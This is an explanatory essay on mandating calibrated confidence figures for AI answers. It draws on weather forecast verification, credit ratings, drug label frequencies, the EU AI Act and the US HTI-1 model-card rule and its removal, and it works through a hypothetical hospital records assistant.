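# Requiring AI systems to state calibrated confidence: lessons from credit ratings, drug labels and weather forecasts

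## What a calibrated risk statement is, and who already makes them

A risk statement is a published claim about how likely something is, such as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, a top grade on a bond, or a drug label reporting that 4 in 100 patients had a side effect during a trial. Weather services, rating agencies and drug manufacturers have issued such statements for decades, mostly to readers who cannot check them. AI systems could issue them too. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, suggest that a chatbot could display a confidence score next to its answers, so that people could use the chatbot where it performs well and avoid harm where it doesn't.

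If a law required such a score, the score would be useful only if it matched the results, so that answers marked 90% turned out right about nine times in ten. It would also have to be higher for answers that are likely to be right than for those likely to be wrong. A system can match its results perfectly by giving every answer the same score, but that score doesn't help anyone tell which answers are more likely to be right.

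### Calibration and resolution

Stated confidence is the probability that a system or forecaster attaches to a claim. It is calibrated if it matches how often such claims turn out to be true. Rudner and Toner illustrate this with a program that reads eye scans for signs of retinal disease. If the program is calibrated, half of the scans it marks at 50% come from diseased eyes, as do 80% of those it marks at 80%. Doctors can use such figures even when they are low. A patient with a 0.1% chance of disease and a patient with a 30% chance are both probably healthy, but a doctor would likely make different decisions about further tests for each.

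Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so testing it requires many cases with known results. A forecaster who gives 90% confidence to a claim that turns out to be false may have done nothing wrong, since one in ten such claims should be false.

Two forecasters predict rain over the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The base rate, which is the overall share of cases in which the event happens, is therefore 30%. Meteorologists call the base rate "climatology" and often call calibration "reliability". Forecaster A says 30% every morning. It rains on 30% of those days, so A is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B says 80% on 30 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. B says 10% on another 60 days, and it rains on 6. B says 0% on the remaining 10 days, and they all stay dry. B is also perfectly calibrated.

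The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and a lower score is better. A's error is 0.7 on each of the 30 wet days and 0.3 on each of the 70 dry ones, so the squares add up to 30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09 = 21. Over 100 days that gives a score of 0.21. For B the sum runs like this:

| B's stated chance | Days | Rainy days | Sum of squared errors |
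|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 24 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64 = 4.8 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 54 × 0.01 = 5.4 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 10.2, and the score 0.102, less than half of A's.

B's forecasts have more resolution than A's, meaning that the stated probabilities better separate the cases that turn out true from those that do not. Suppose a caterer can hire a tent for $100 a day and loses $500 if rain falls on an event without one. Hiring a tent pays on average whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. With A's forecasts, the caterer hires a tent every day and spends $10,000, as would someone who knew only the base rate. With B's forecasts, the caterer hires a tent on 30 days for $3,000 and loses another $3,000 to rain on 6 of the other days. The total is $6,000, which is $4,000 less than with A's forecasts.

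The Brier score also splits into parts that show where a forecaster gained or lost. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, set out the standard division:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration penalty − resolution

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of days given that probability on which it rained. It is zero for both A and B. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, which is zero for A and 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.108 for B. Subtracting B's resolution from the uncertainty gives its score, 0.21 − 0.108 = 0.102.

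A third forecaster, C, makes the same forecasts as B but is overconfident, saying 100% wherever B says 80%. C's calibration penalty is 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012, which brings C's score to 0.114, still far better than A's. A rule that required only calibration would pass A, whose forecasts are useless, and fail C, whose forecasts are nearly as good as B's. C's fault is also easier to correct, because anyone with the past results can see that C's "100%" means 80% and adjust for it, while no such adjustment would help A. Until someone makes that adjustment, though, the fault can do damage. A reader who drops all precautions only when told that something is certain would be wrong to do so on 6 of the 30 days when C says 100%.

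Scores from different tasks do not compare directly, because some events are harder to predict than others. Bickel and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the base-rate score. B removes 0.108 of 0.21, or 51%. Real forecasters seldom do so well. Diemer (1966), in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs*, reports on a six-month trial in which weather offices across the western United States forecast the chance of rain several times a day. On average the local offices improved on the base rate by 21% for the first 36 hours and by 6% for the next 36. The trial's instructions told forecasters to expect this: the further ahead they looked, the closer their figures should come to the base rate. Low resolution can simply be honest. A forecaster with little to go on ought to sound like A, and a rule that punished this would be inviting people to invent differences. (The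 Brier score gives no reward for inventing them, since forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.)

### Credit ratings, drug labels and rain forecasts

Credit ratings are the oldest of the public risk statements considered here. John Moody published grades for US railroad bonds in 1909, and the firms that became Standard & Poor's and Fitch followed between 1916 and 1924, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report. A rating is a letter grade, from AAA downwards, for the risk that a borrower will not pay, though Moody's grades also reflect how much the lender would lose. Investors originally paid to see the grades, but during the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they graded. From 1931 US bank rules let banks value bonds with high enough grades more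 favourably. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, created the status of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" for agencies whose grades it would accept in its rules.

Credit rating agencies choose whether to register, and the disclosure duties apply to those that do. *Disclosure requirements*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a registered agency to publish a form whenever it issues or changes a rating. Item 12 of the form covers the rating's past performance, if any, and the "expected probability of default". As written, the item comes close to a stated confidence, but when the SEC adopted the rule in 2014, it accepted that ratings generally rank borrowers by risk and do not express a particular default probability. It did not expect agencies to change what their letter ratings mean, and it let them fill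 in the item with historical default statistics for the class of rating.

The agency must also post its rating histories on its website, free and in machine-readable form, and update them at least monthly. It may hold back each rating action for twelve months if the issuer paid for the rating, and for twenty-four months otherwise. The person responsible for the rating signs a statement that the rating rests solely on the merits of the borrower or bond, but the statement does not promise accuracy. So US law requires registered agencies to publish a track record and some information about expected defaults, but the disclosure rule does not require the expected defaults to match the record.

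A drug label, in the sense used here, is the long document of prescribing information for doctors that a manufacturer writes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approves. The format rules date from June 1979, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drugs* (2005). The FDA overhauled them in 2006. The changes in the Federal Register's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) included a summary at the front and a revised definition of "adverse reaction", meant to make that part of the label more useful to practitioners.

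The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines an adverse reaction as an undesirable effect that there is some basis to believe the drug caused. Manufacturers must list the reactions that occurred in clinical trials at or above a chosen rate, and give the rate for both the drug and its comparison, such as a placebo. They may depart from this if they cannot determine the figures or if the comparison would mislead. If they have no reliable comparative rates, they use broad frequency ranges or a description. They list reactions found through spontaneous reports after the drug is on sale separately, and need not give rates for them.

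A percentage on a drug label is a record of what happened in trials, not a forecast. A figure of 4% means that 4 in 100 trial patients had the reaction, and the rate among ordinary patients may be higher or lower. For tables that readers might misinterpret, FDA slides on this part of the label offer a footnote saying that the figures are not an adequate basis for comparing rates between drugs. The closest thing to a duty of accuracy is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin*, which requires manufacturers to update a label when new information makes it "inaccurate, false, or misleading". This rule applies once someone has found that a rate is wrong, but it does not by itself require anyone to compare the trial rates with what happens in practice.

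Of the three, rain forecasts come closest to a true statement of confidence. The probability of precipitation is the chance of measurable rain or snow, at least 0.01 inch of water, at a given point during a stated period. A Weather Bureau office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued numerical rain probabilities as early as 1920, but the nationwide programme began in 1965, according to *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973). The Bureau, which later became the National Weather Service, had found that forecasters used words inconsistently, with some writing "chance" for a probability of 50% and others for one below 20%. George Cressman, a director at the Bureau, argued in a June 1965 memorandum, which Diemer reprints, that the public should know how uncertain a forecast was and that probability was the most practical way to tell them.

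The western offices in Diemer's trial made their forecasts from October 1965 to March 1966 but were told not to release them, so that forecasters could practise and the Bureau could score the results before deciding whether to issue such forecasts to the public. Murphy and Winkler report some early resistance from forecasters and the public, which had faded by the early 1970s.

The U.S. Code's *Duties of Secretary of Commerce* (2024) makes the Secretary responsible for forecasting the weather and issuing storm warnings, but does not list stating probabilities among the duties. The National Weather Service decides what its forecasts contain through internal directives. One of them, *WFO Public Weather Forecast Products Specifications* (2020), lets regions decide whether forecasters add preliminary rain probabilities to the technical discussion behind a forecast.

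Even so, the published probabilities are fairly accurate. Bickel and colleagues collected almost 13 million rain probabilities from the Weather Service and two private companies between November 2008 and October 2010, and compared them with observations at 734 stations. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's average forecast for the next day was 20.1%, and rain or snow fell 21.8% of the time. Three days ahead, the average forecast was 16.8%, against the same 21.8%. Part of that gap may arise because the agency showed no figure for 0% and usually none for 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as zero. Comparing averages is only a crude check, which Forecaster A would also pass, but few other fields allow even that check on such a scale. *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a review by Murphy and Winkler, describes the field as unique in having very large sets of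 probability forecasts that have been evaluated in detail.

None of these issuers has a clear legal duty to be calibrated. Weather forecasts are the least regulated and the easiest for outsiders to check, because the event is simple and a rain gauge shows within days whether it rained. Someone drafting a rule for AI will find precedents for publishing a track record and correcting known errors, but no clause to copy that requires calibration.

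### A hospital assistant with 10,000 answers a month

A hospital might give its doctors an AI assistant that answers questions from patients' records, such as whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin or when the last kidney test was. In this example, the assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, each with a numerical confidence. The firm that built it is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. AI laws so far have mostly covered a system's overall accuracy rather than its confidence in each answer.

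Suppose 9,200 of the month's answers are right and 800 are wrong. The provider could label every answer "92%". That figure would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736, but a doctor couldn't use it to tell which answers to check.

A better version marks 8,000 answers at 98%, of which 160 are wrong, and 2,000 at 68%, of which 640 are wrong. It is also perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.0592, about 20% better than the base-rate score of 0.0736, which is close to the improvement the western weather offices achieved for the first day and a half. Although the drop is small, doctors who look up the original record for every answer marked 68% will find 640 of the 800 errors, compared with about 160 if they checked 2,000 answers at random.

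To interpret the figure, though, they would need to know the assistant's usual accuracy. The assistant is usually right 92% of the time, so a figure of 68% means these answers are four times as likely as the average to be wrong, even though 68% sounds fairly safe on its own. The Weather Bureau had the same problem in dry places. A December 1965 note to its western offices pointed out that where rain falls only 4% of the time, a forecast of 20% is five times the normal chance and should count as relatively high. The weather offices could look up the normal chance and read the result off a gauge, whereas the hospital would first need somebody to decide which of the 10,000 answers were right.

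## What existing AI rules ask providers to disclose

European and US rules make some AI providers disclose how well their systems perform. The figures are averages, and the provider usually puts them in a document for the organisation that buys the system. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US rules on health software and medical devices require a system to state its confidence in an individual answer.

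### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients, and AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do.

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy the deployer should expect. They must include the system's performance for particular groups of people where appropriate, and information that helps the deployer interpret the output where applicable.

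The Act does not define accuracy or specify a metric, and the choice of metric can greatly change the figure a provider declares. Suppose 6% of a hospital's patients have had a bad reaction to penicillin. An assistant that answered "no reaction" for every patient would be right 94% of the time, so its provider could declare 94% accuracy even though the assistant missed every patient at risk. If the law instead required the provider to declare the share of past reactions that the assistant found, the figure would be zero.

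Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the European Commission has accepted for the purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that the Commission asked to write the standards, missed their 2025 deadline. The Commission cited the delay in November 2025 when it proposed to postpone the high-risk duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Those duties would have started to apply in August 2026. Under the Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

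The hospital assistant from the previous section shows how little a doctor can learn from a declared average. Before selling it, the provider tested it on 3,000 questions. Most were easy, such as the date of the last kidney test. The rest were hard and required finding the answer in years of typed notes.

| Kind of question | Share answered correctly | Provider's test | One month at the hospital |
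|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 2,600 | 8,000 |
| Hard | 68% | 400 | 2,000 |
| All | | 3,000, of which 94% right | 10,000, of which 92% right |

The provider truthfully declares the 94% accuracy it measured in its test. But whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin is a hard question, and the answer has a 32% chance of being wrong, while a doctor relying on the instructions would expect 6%. The 94% figure is also slightly too high for the hospital as a whole, because its doctors ask a larger share of hard questions than the provider did. Article 13 might oblige the provider to warn that accuracy falls on questions about typed notes, since that is a foreseeable circumstance. Even then, the doctor would have to remember the warning and recognise which questions it covers, with nothing on the screen to help.

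The Act names accuracy explicitly but not confidence. A regulator might still read a duty to disclose confidence into Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A doctor arguably cannot use an answer appropriately without knowing whether it is one of the less reliable ones. But the duty to supply information for interpreting output applies only "where applicable". The Act also does not specify what event a confidence figure should refer to or how closely the figure must match results, so any duty to disclose confidence should be written explicitly.

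The assistant might not be high-risk. In the EU, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, but software that only stores and retrieves records generally does not. An assistant that answers questions from the record is a borderline case, and if it does not count as a medical device, Articles 13 and 15 do not apply to it.

### The proposal for general-purpose models

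A firm that sells an assistant like this one often builds it on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The AI Act has separate rules for such models, which since August 2025 have required their makers to give firms that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do.

In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) argued that every model in real use should be required to include uncertainty estimation, a family of methods for attaching a measure of doubt to a model's outputs. They argued that this could help providers meet several of the Act's requirements, including those on transparency and accuracy.

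The dilemma in their title comes from another part of the Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so carries extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some methods of estimating uncertainty need a lot of extra computation, such as training several versions of a model and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If a company trained five versions with 3 × 10²⁴ operations each, every version would be well under the threshold, but the total of 1.5 × 10²⁵ would exceed it if regulators counted all five together. The company would then face heavier regulation because it had tried to measure its model's uncertainty. The problem is real but limited, since methods that work on a finished model add little or nothing to the training total.

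The EU has not adopted the proposal. The Commission published a code of practice for makers of general-purpose models in July 2025, with a form for documenting each model. The information on the form includes the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use, but there is no entry for how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### The US model card and its removal

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act, but for two years it had a detailed disclosure rule for AI in health care. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified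 software.

In December 2023 ONC completed a rule called HTI-1. HHS (2023) described its transparency requirements for AI as the first of their kind. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to provide 31 pieces of information about the tool. ONC called these "source attributes", and most other people called the whole set a "model card" or compared it to a nutrition label.

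ONC's guide for developers, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists all 31 items. Many are background, covering who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data the developer trained it on, and what the developer did about bias. Seven concern measured performance. For six of these, the developer had to report the tool's validity and fairness in data from the same source as the training data, in data from elsewhere, and in the hospital's own data. The seventh was a list of any studies of whether the tool improved patients' health.

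The requirements were looser than the long list suggests. ONC did not prescribe a particular measure of validity, so a developer could report calibration, overall accuracy or something else. Developers could enter "Unknown" for information they had looked for but could not get. The software only had to make the card available to "a limited set of identified users", whom each hospital could choose, and ONC left the layout to developers and their customers. If a hospital added its own tool or bought one separately, the record software needed blank fields for the card, but the record software's developer did not have to fill them in.

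If the hospital assistant had been part of certified record software, it would probably have needed a card, although ONC let developers decide whether a tool met the definition. The card could have listed 94% accuracy on the developer's own test questions and "Unknown" for data from anywhere else. None of the 31 items required a figure beside each answer.

ONC nevertheless expected that hospitals with better information would choose and use more accurate tools, which it estimated could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone.

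In December 2025, under a new administration, the same office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to remove the cards in a rule known as HTI-5 (ASTP/ONC, 2025). President Trump had revoked the executive order on AI safety whose goals HTI-1 shared, and had told agencies to review what they had done under it. The office also said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited an item on a card, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It had found no sign of the savings it had forecast. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and that the requirement was costly, held back innovation and did not apply to competitors outside the certification programme.

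Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The claim about clinicians is plausible, but it came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the firms that had to produce the cards and stood to gain from the claim. The lack of public evidence is a weaker point than it sounds, because the cards had been in use for less than a year and the rule did not require anyone to count how often users opened them. Hospitals could also legally limit access to a few people, so low use at the bedside would not show that the cards had failed. However, ONC had based the requirement on a forecast, and supporters of the cards had no measured benefit to cite either.

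California's attorney general gave the fullest reply in February 2026 (California Department of Justice, 2026). The department had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they used commercial decision tools. Many answered that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally could not see how it was built. The attorney general argued that if doctors found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them rather than abolish them. Removing the cards would also shift work onto hospitals, because a federal nondiscrimination rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex or age.

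The letter cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology firms, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. It also reports that 36 health systems had adopted the coalition's own version of a model card. Members of a group devoted to trustworthy AI could be expected to want information, and the survey does not show that they act on it. The adoptions are better evidence, because the federal rule did not require those health systems to use the coalition's card. Neither figure shows whether the cards changed any decision, which is what ONC asked.

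ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. In the opening pages of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC describes the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers, give them and health care providers more flexibility, and support innovation. From 28 December 2026, developers of certified software no longer have to supply the cards or update them. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends the related duty to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is ONC's estimate of savings from the entire rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it gives little indication of what the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the rule in general terms.

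Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary written for hospitals, reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers. The people who decide whether to buy a sepsis alert, and those who monitor it afterwards, had good reason to study how the developer validated it, even if a doctor on a night shift was never likely to. Without the card, these buyers and monitors will have such information only if the hospital asks for it in its contract. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but removed the requirement because, it said, clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

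ONC had also proposed to drop all 13 of the programme's privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that favours the rule, reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed thinks it is sensible to regulate security, which buyers cannot easily check for themselves, and to leave vendors' explanations of their AI to the market. But a small hospital cannot check a vendor's accuracy figures any more easily than its encryption, and has no more bargaining power when it asks for them.

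The dispute is relevant to a rule about stated confidence because such a rule would also serve different readers. The confidence figure beside an answer is for the doctor, while the record of how well such figures have matched results is for the buyer and the safety team. ONC judged the cards by whether clinicians opened them, although the cards suited buyers. HTI-1's defenders had little evidence to answer with, because the rule had not named its main readers or provided for measuring their use of the cards. A drafter can avoid that problem by naming the reader of each figure in the rule and requiring a count of how often those readers consult it. Those readers may still misunderstand the figure, which is a separate problem that drug labels illustrate.

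### What remains in the United States

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs. Its binding rules on device labels require directions and warnings, but they predate modern AI and do not require the kind of accuracy figures that the AI Act does. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that a device's label explain that the device uses AI and describe its inputs and outputs, its performance in testing and its known limits, and it suggests a model card as one way to present this information. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

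The usual performance figures for such devices are sensitivity, the share of ill patients the device flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Neither gives the probability that a flagged patient is ill. Suppose a device has 90% for both and a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 90 ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 8% of the 1,080 flagged patients are ill. In a specialist unit where 3,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, the same device flags 2,700 ill patients and 700 healthy ones, so 79% of flagged patients are ill. The label would be identical in both places. A doctor could calculate the probability from the label and the local base rate, but few doctors have time to do this for every patient, whereas software could do it instantly.

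The FDA's reach is also limited. Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, chiefly software that lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA does not review many of the tools in record software, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for them. That rule concerns bias and does not cover how often a tool is right. The hospital assistant could well fall outside the FDA's review too, if it displays the passage from the record on which it based its answer.

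In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the promise and "unique risks" of generative AI for patient care and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper imposes no duties, but anyone who wants confidence figures on medical devices that use generative AI can ask for them before the agency settles its policy.

A 2020 Washington State law requires state and local agencies to publish a report before using a facial recognition system. The report must include the system's rate of false matches and explain how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. This requirement is firmer than anything in HTI-1 because it specifies the type of error, sets a threshold and does not leave the measurement to the seller. However, these error rates are averages and do not measure the reliability of the particular match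 a police officer is looking at.

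## Defining the event that the probability refers to

A rule that requires a confidence figure beside each answer has to define which event the figure refers to. Nobody can check "90% likely to be right" without knowing what counts as right, over what period, and for which set of answers. Weather forecasters settled these points in advance for rain. Rating agencies and drug manufacturers left some of them open, which makes their statements much harder to check.

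### Rain at a point

A forecast chance of rain is the probability that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a given point during a stated period. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, a one-page explanation for the public, puts that period at 1 to 12 hours and lists things the figure does not mean, such as the share of the area that will get wet, the share of the time it will rain, or how heavy the rain will be. A forecast of 100% means only that you will get wet at some point, perhaps for just a minute. Many people misread the figure, but anyone can still check it against a rain gauge.

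Changing any part of the event's definition changes the correct probability. If the chance of rain is 30% in each half of a day, and the two halves are independent, the chance for the whole day is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. On a day of scattered showers, each garden in a city may have a 30% chance of rain while rain somewhere in the city is almost certain. A forecaster who could choose the period and the area afterwards could defend almost any figure.

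The National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* (2009), an internal directive since superseded, set detailed rules in advance for scoring rain forecasts. The agency took the forecasts that each office issued at about 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., ignored later amendments, and compared them with gauge readings for set 12-hour periods up to a week ahead. Software checked the gauge readings against other data. Forecasters could use only twelve probabilities: 0, 5, 10, 20 and so on up to 100%. For each one, the agency calculated how often measurable rain had fallen.

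The agency had more choice in how it verified winter storm warnings. Under the directive's strict method, only an ice storm could confirm an ice storm warning. Under its generic method, a blizzard or heavy snow also counted, and the agency used this method in its performance reports under federal law. Every warning that passes the strict test also passes the generic one, so the generic method can never make the agency's record look worse. It may still suit a driver who would stay home in any of these storms, but it would mislead a power company worried about ice on its lines.

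### Letter grades and default rates

A credit rating has no comparable definition of the event. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) describes ratings as opinions of "ordinal, horizon-free credit risk". They rank borrowers but are not set to match specific default rates or tied to a particular period.

Moody's argues that if grades were tied to fixed default rates, many would have to change whenever the economy improved or worsened, and most of those changes would soon have to be reversed. The argument is reasonable for grades that investors and contracts rely on for years, but it does not apply to an AI system, which produces a new figure with each answer and has no old one to revise.

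Researchers can test a ranking only by checking its order. Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013), in *Bank ratings*, compared the order in which the agencies ranked banks between 1990 and 2011 with the order of the banks' default risk two years later, as estimated by a Moody's model that draws on share prices. In normal times the ratings carried information about later risk only for the lowest-rated quarter of banks, and overall an A-rated bank was as likely to get into distress as an AAA-rated one. Hau and colleagues chose this test because they did not want to hold the agencies to an unreasonable standard. Moody's itself was inconsistent about the right standard. In 1999 it described stable expected default rates as one of its goals, but in 2006 it called its ratings ordinal.

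The agencies also rank different things. According to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, S&P and Fitch base their grades on default probability, although S&P allows a debt's seniority to affect its grade. Moody's uses expected loss, which is the default probability multiplied by the share of the debt that investors would lose in a default. Suppose a secured bond and an unsecured bond each have a 2% chance of default over five years. If investors would lose 60% of their money in a default on the unsecured bond, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2%. If they would lose 10% on the secured bond, its expected loss is 0.2%. A scale based purely on default probability would give both bonds the same grade. The five-year loss benchmarks that Moody's uses in some of its models would place the unsecured bond at Baa3 and the secured one at A2, four steps higher. The Commission's staff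 noted that investors and regulators nevertheless tended to treat the agencies' grades as roughly equivalent.

Those benchmarks fit poorly with the idea that a grade implies no particular rate. Moody's needs them mainly for securitised debt, which consists of bonds paid from a pool of loans such as mortgages. A model estimates the expected loss on each bond, and analysts compare that estimate with the benchmarks when they choose a grade. The five-year benchmark is 0.0016% for Aaa, or $16 on a $1 million bond, and 0.605% for Baa1, or $6,050.

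Moody's built the underlying tables in 1989. It set the ten-year default rates for four grades equal to the historical rates for corporate borrowers since 1970, set the rates for Aaa and Aa2 below the historical ones, and interpolated the rest. By 2023 it had not revised the tables, and it warned that they were "not intended to match historical or future ratings performance". An investor could therefore buy a bond whose rating was based on a numerical target but could not hold Moody's to that target.

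The agencies did claim that a letter meant the same thing for every kind of debt. The president of S&P told Congress in 2011 that the firm had always had "one scale". Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), in *Credit ratings across asset classes*, tested the claim on three decades of Moody's ratings. The Review of Finance, which published the paper, summarises the results for debt with an A rating:

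| Kind of debt | Share of A-rated debt that defaulted, 1980–2010 | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| US municipal | 0.00% | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Financial firms | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured (securitised) | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Structured debt rated A defaulted about 53 times as often as corporate debt with the same rating. The grades also ranked debt by default risk less accurately within structured debt than within corporate debt, as measured by the accuracy ratio. This ratio measures how well the grades rank eventual defaulters below other debt. Random grades would score zero, and higher is better.

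The municipal figure comes from a sample of bonds, so some A-rated municipal bonds outside it may have defaulted. Such defaults are rare. S&P Global puts the average yearly default rate on US public-sector debt outside housing at 0.028% for 1986 to 2024, across all its grades. The structured figure is largely a result of the 2008 crisis, but Moody's also raised or lowered its grades more often in some classes than in others, and not only in the crisis years. The researchers attribute the differences between classes partly to incentives to inflate some ratings and partly to differing underlying risks.

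Moody's now adds "(sf)" to structured finance ratings to discourage anyone from assuming they will behave like other ratings with the same letter, though it still aims to make them broadly equivalent in the long run. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) studied a 2010 change in Moody's scale that had nothing to do with borrowers' finances, and found that ratings still influenced investors and issuers, apart from any effect through regulation.

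An AI provider that labelled its answers "high", "medium" or "low" confidence could use "high" to mean a 99% chance of being correct for questions about dates but 80% for questions about drug reactions. It could then reply to any complaint that it had only promised a ranking. A rule that allows such labels should tie each one to a range of probabilities and hold the provider to that range for every kind of question.

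### Side effects in trial patients

European drug labels use words with numerical limits. The European Commission's guideline on product information sets these bands for the share of patients who have a given reaction:

| Term | Patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | At least 1 in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000 but fewer than 1 in 100 |
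| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000 but fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The frequency bands on drug labels are more definite than the letter grades in credit ratings, however patients interpret the words used for the bands. But the bands do not specify how long the patients took the drug, and trials often exclude people who are frail, pregnant or taking many other medicines.

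US labels have similar gaps. *Evaluation of Adverse Drug Event Information in US Manufacturer Labels* (Harrington, Garcia and Sircar-Ramsewak, 2011) reviewed the labels of 50 widely dispensed drugs. The adverse event rates came from a median of 794 patients, and studies for chronic conditions lasted a median of 84 days. For 19 drugs that patients take long-term, the label had no long-term data. Fewer than half of the labels gave rates by age, and only 18% gave them by sex.

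Both the number of patients and the length of the study limit what a label can show. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 45% chance of not appearing in a trial of 794 patients. A reaction that affects 4% of patients in 84 days would affect about 16% within a year if it kept appearing at the same rate. But many reactions occur mostly in the first weeks or only after years, so a reader cannot safely convert the trial rate into a yearly one.

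The number of adverse reactions recorded in a drug trial depends on how the researchers looked for them. Researchers who ask every patient about headaches each week will record more headaches than those who wait for patients to complain. Harrington and colleagues found that only 12% of drug labels stated how the manufacturer had collected the data.

### What an AI system's confidence could refer to

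A confidence figure for an AI system could refer to at least five different events:

| Unit | What counts as success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Everything in the answer is right | One trivial slip fails a long answer |
| Single claim | That claim is right | Somebody must divide the answer into claims |
| Cited source | The source exists and supports the claim | The source may be wrong |
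| Completed task | The work passes an agreed test by a deadline | The test may miss faults |
| Resulting harm | Nobody comes to harm by relying on the answer | Harm depends on what users do, and may appear late or never come to light |

A probability can be much lower when it refers to a whole answer than when it refers to a single claim. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital assistant to summarise a patient's history, and the summary contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake does not change the chance of another, the chance that all 20 claims are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the whole summary to have a 95% chance of being right, each claim would need a chance of about 99.7%.

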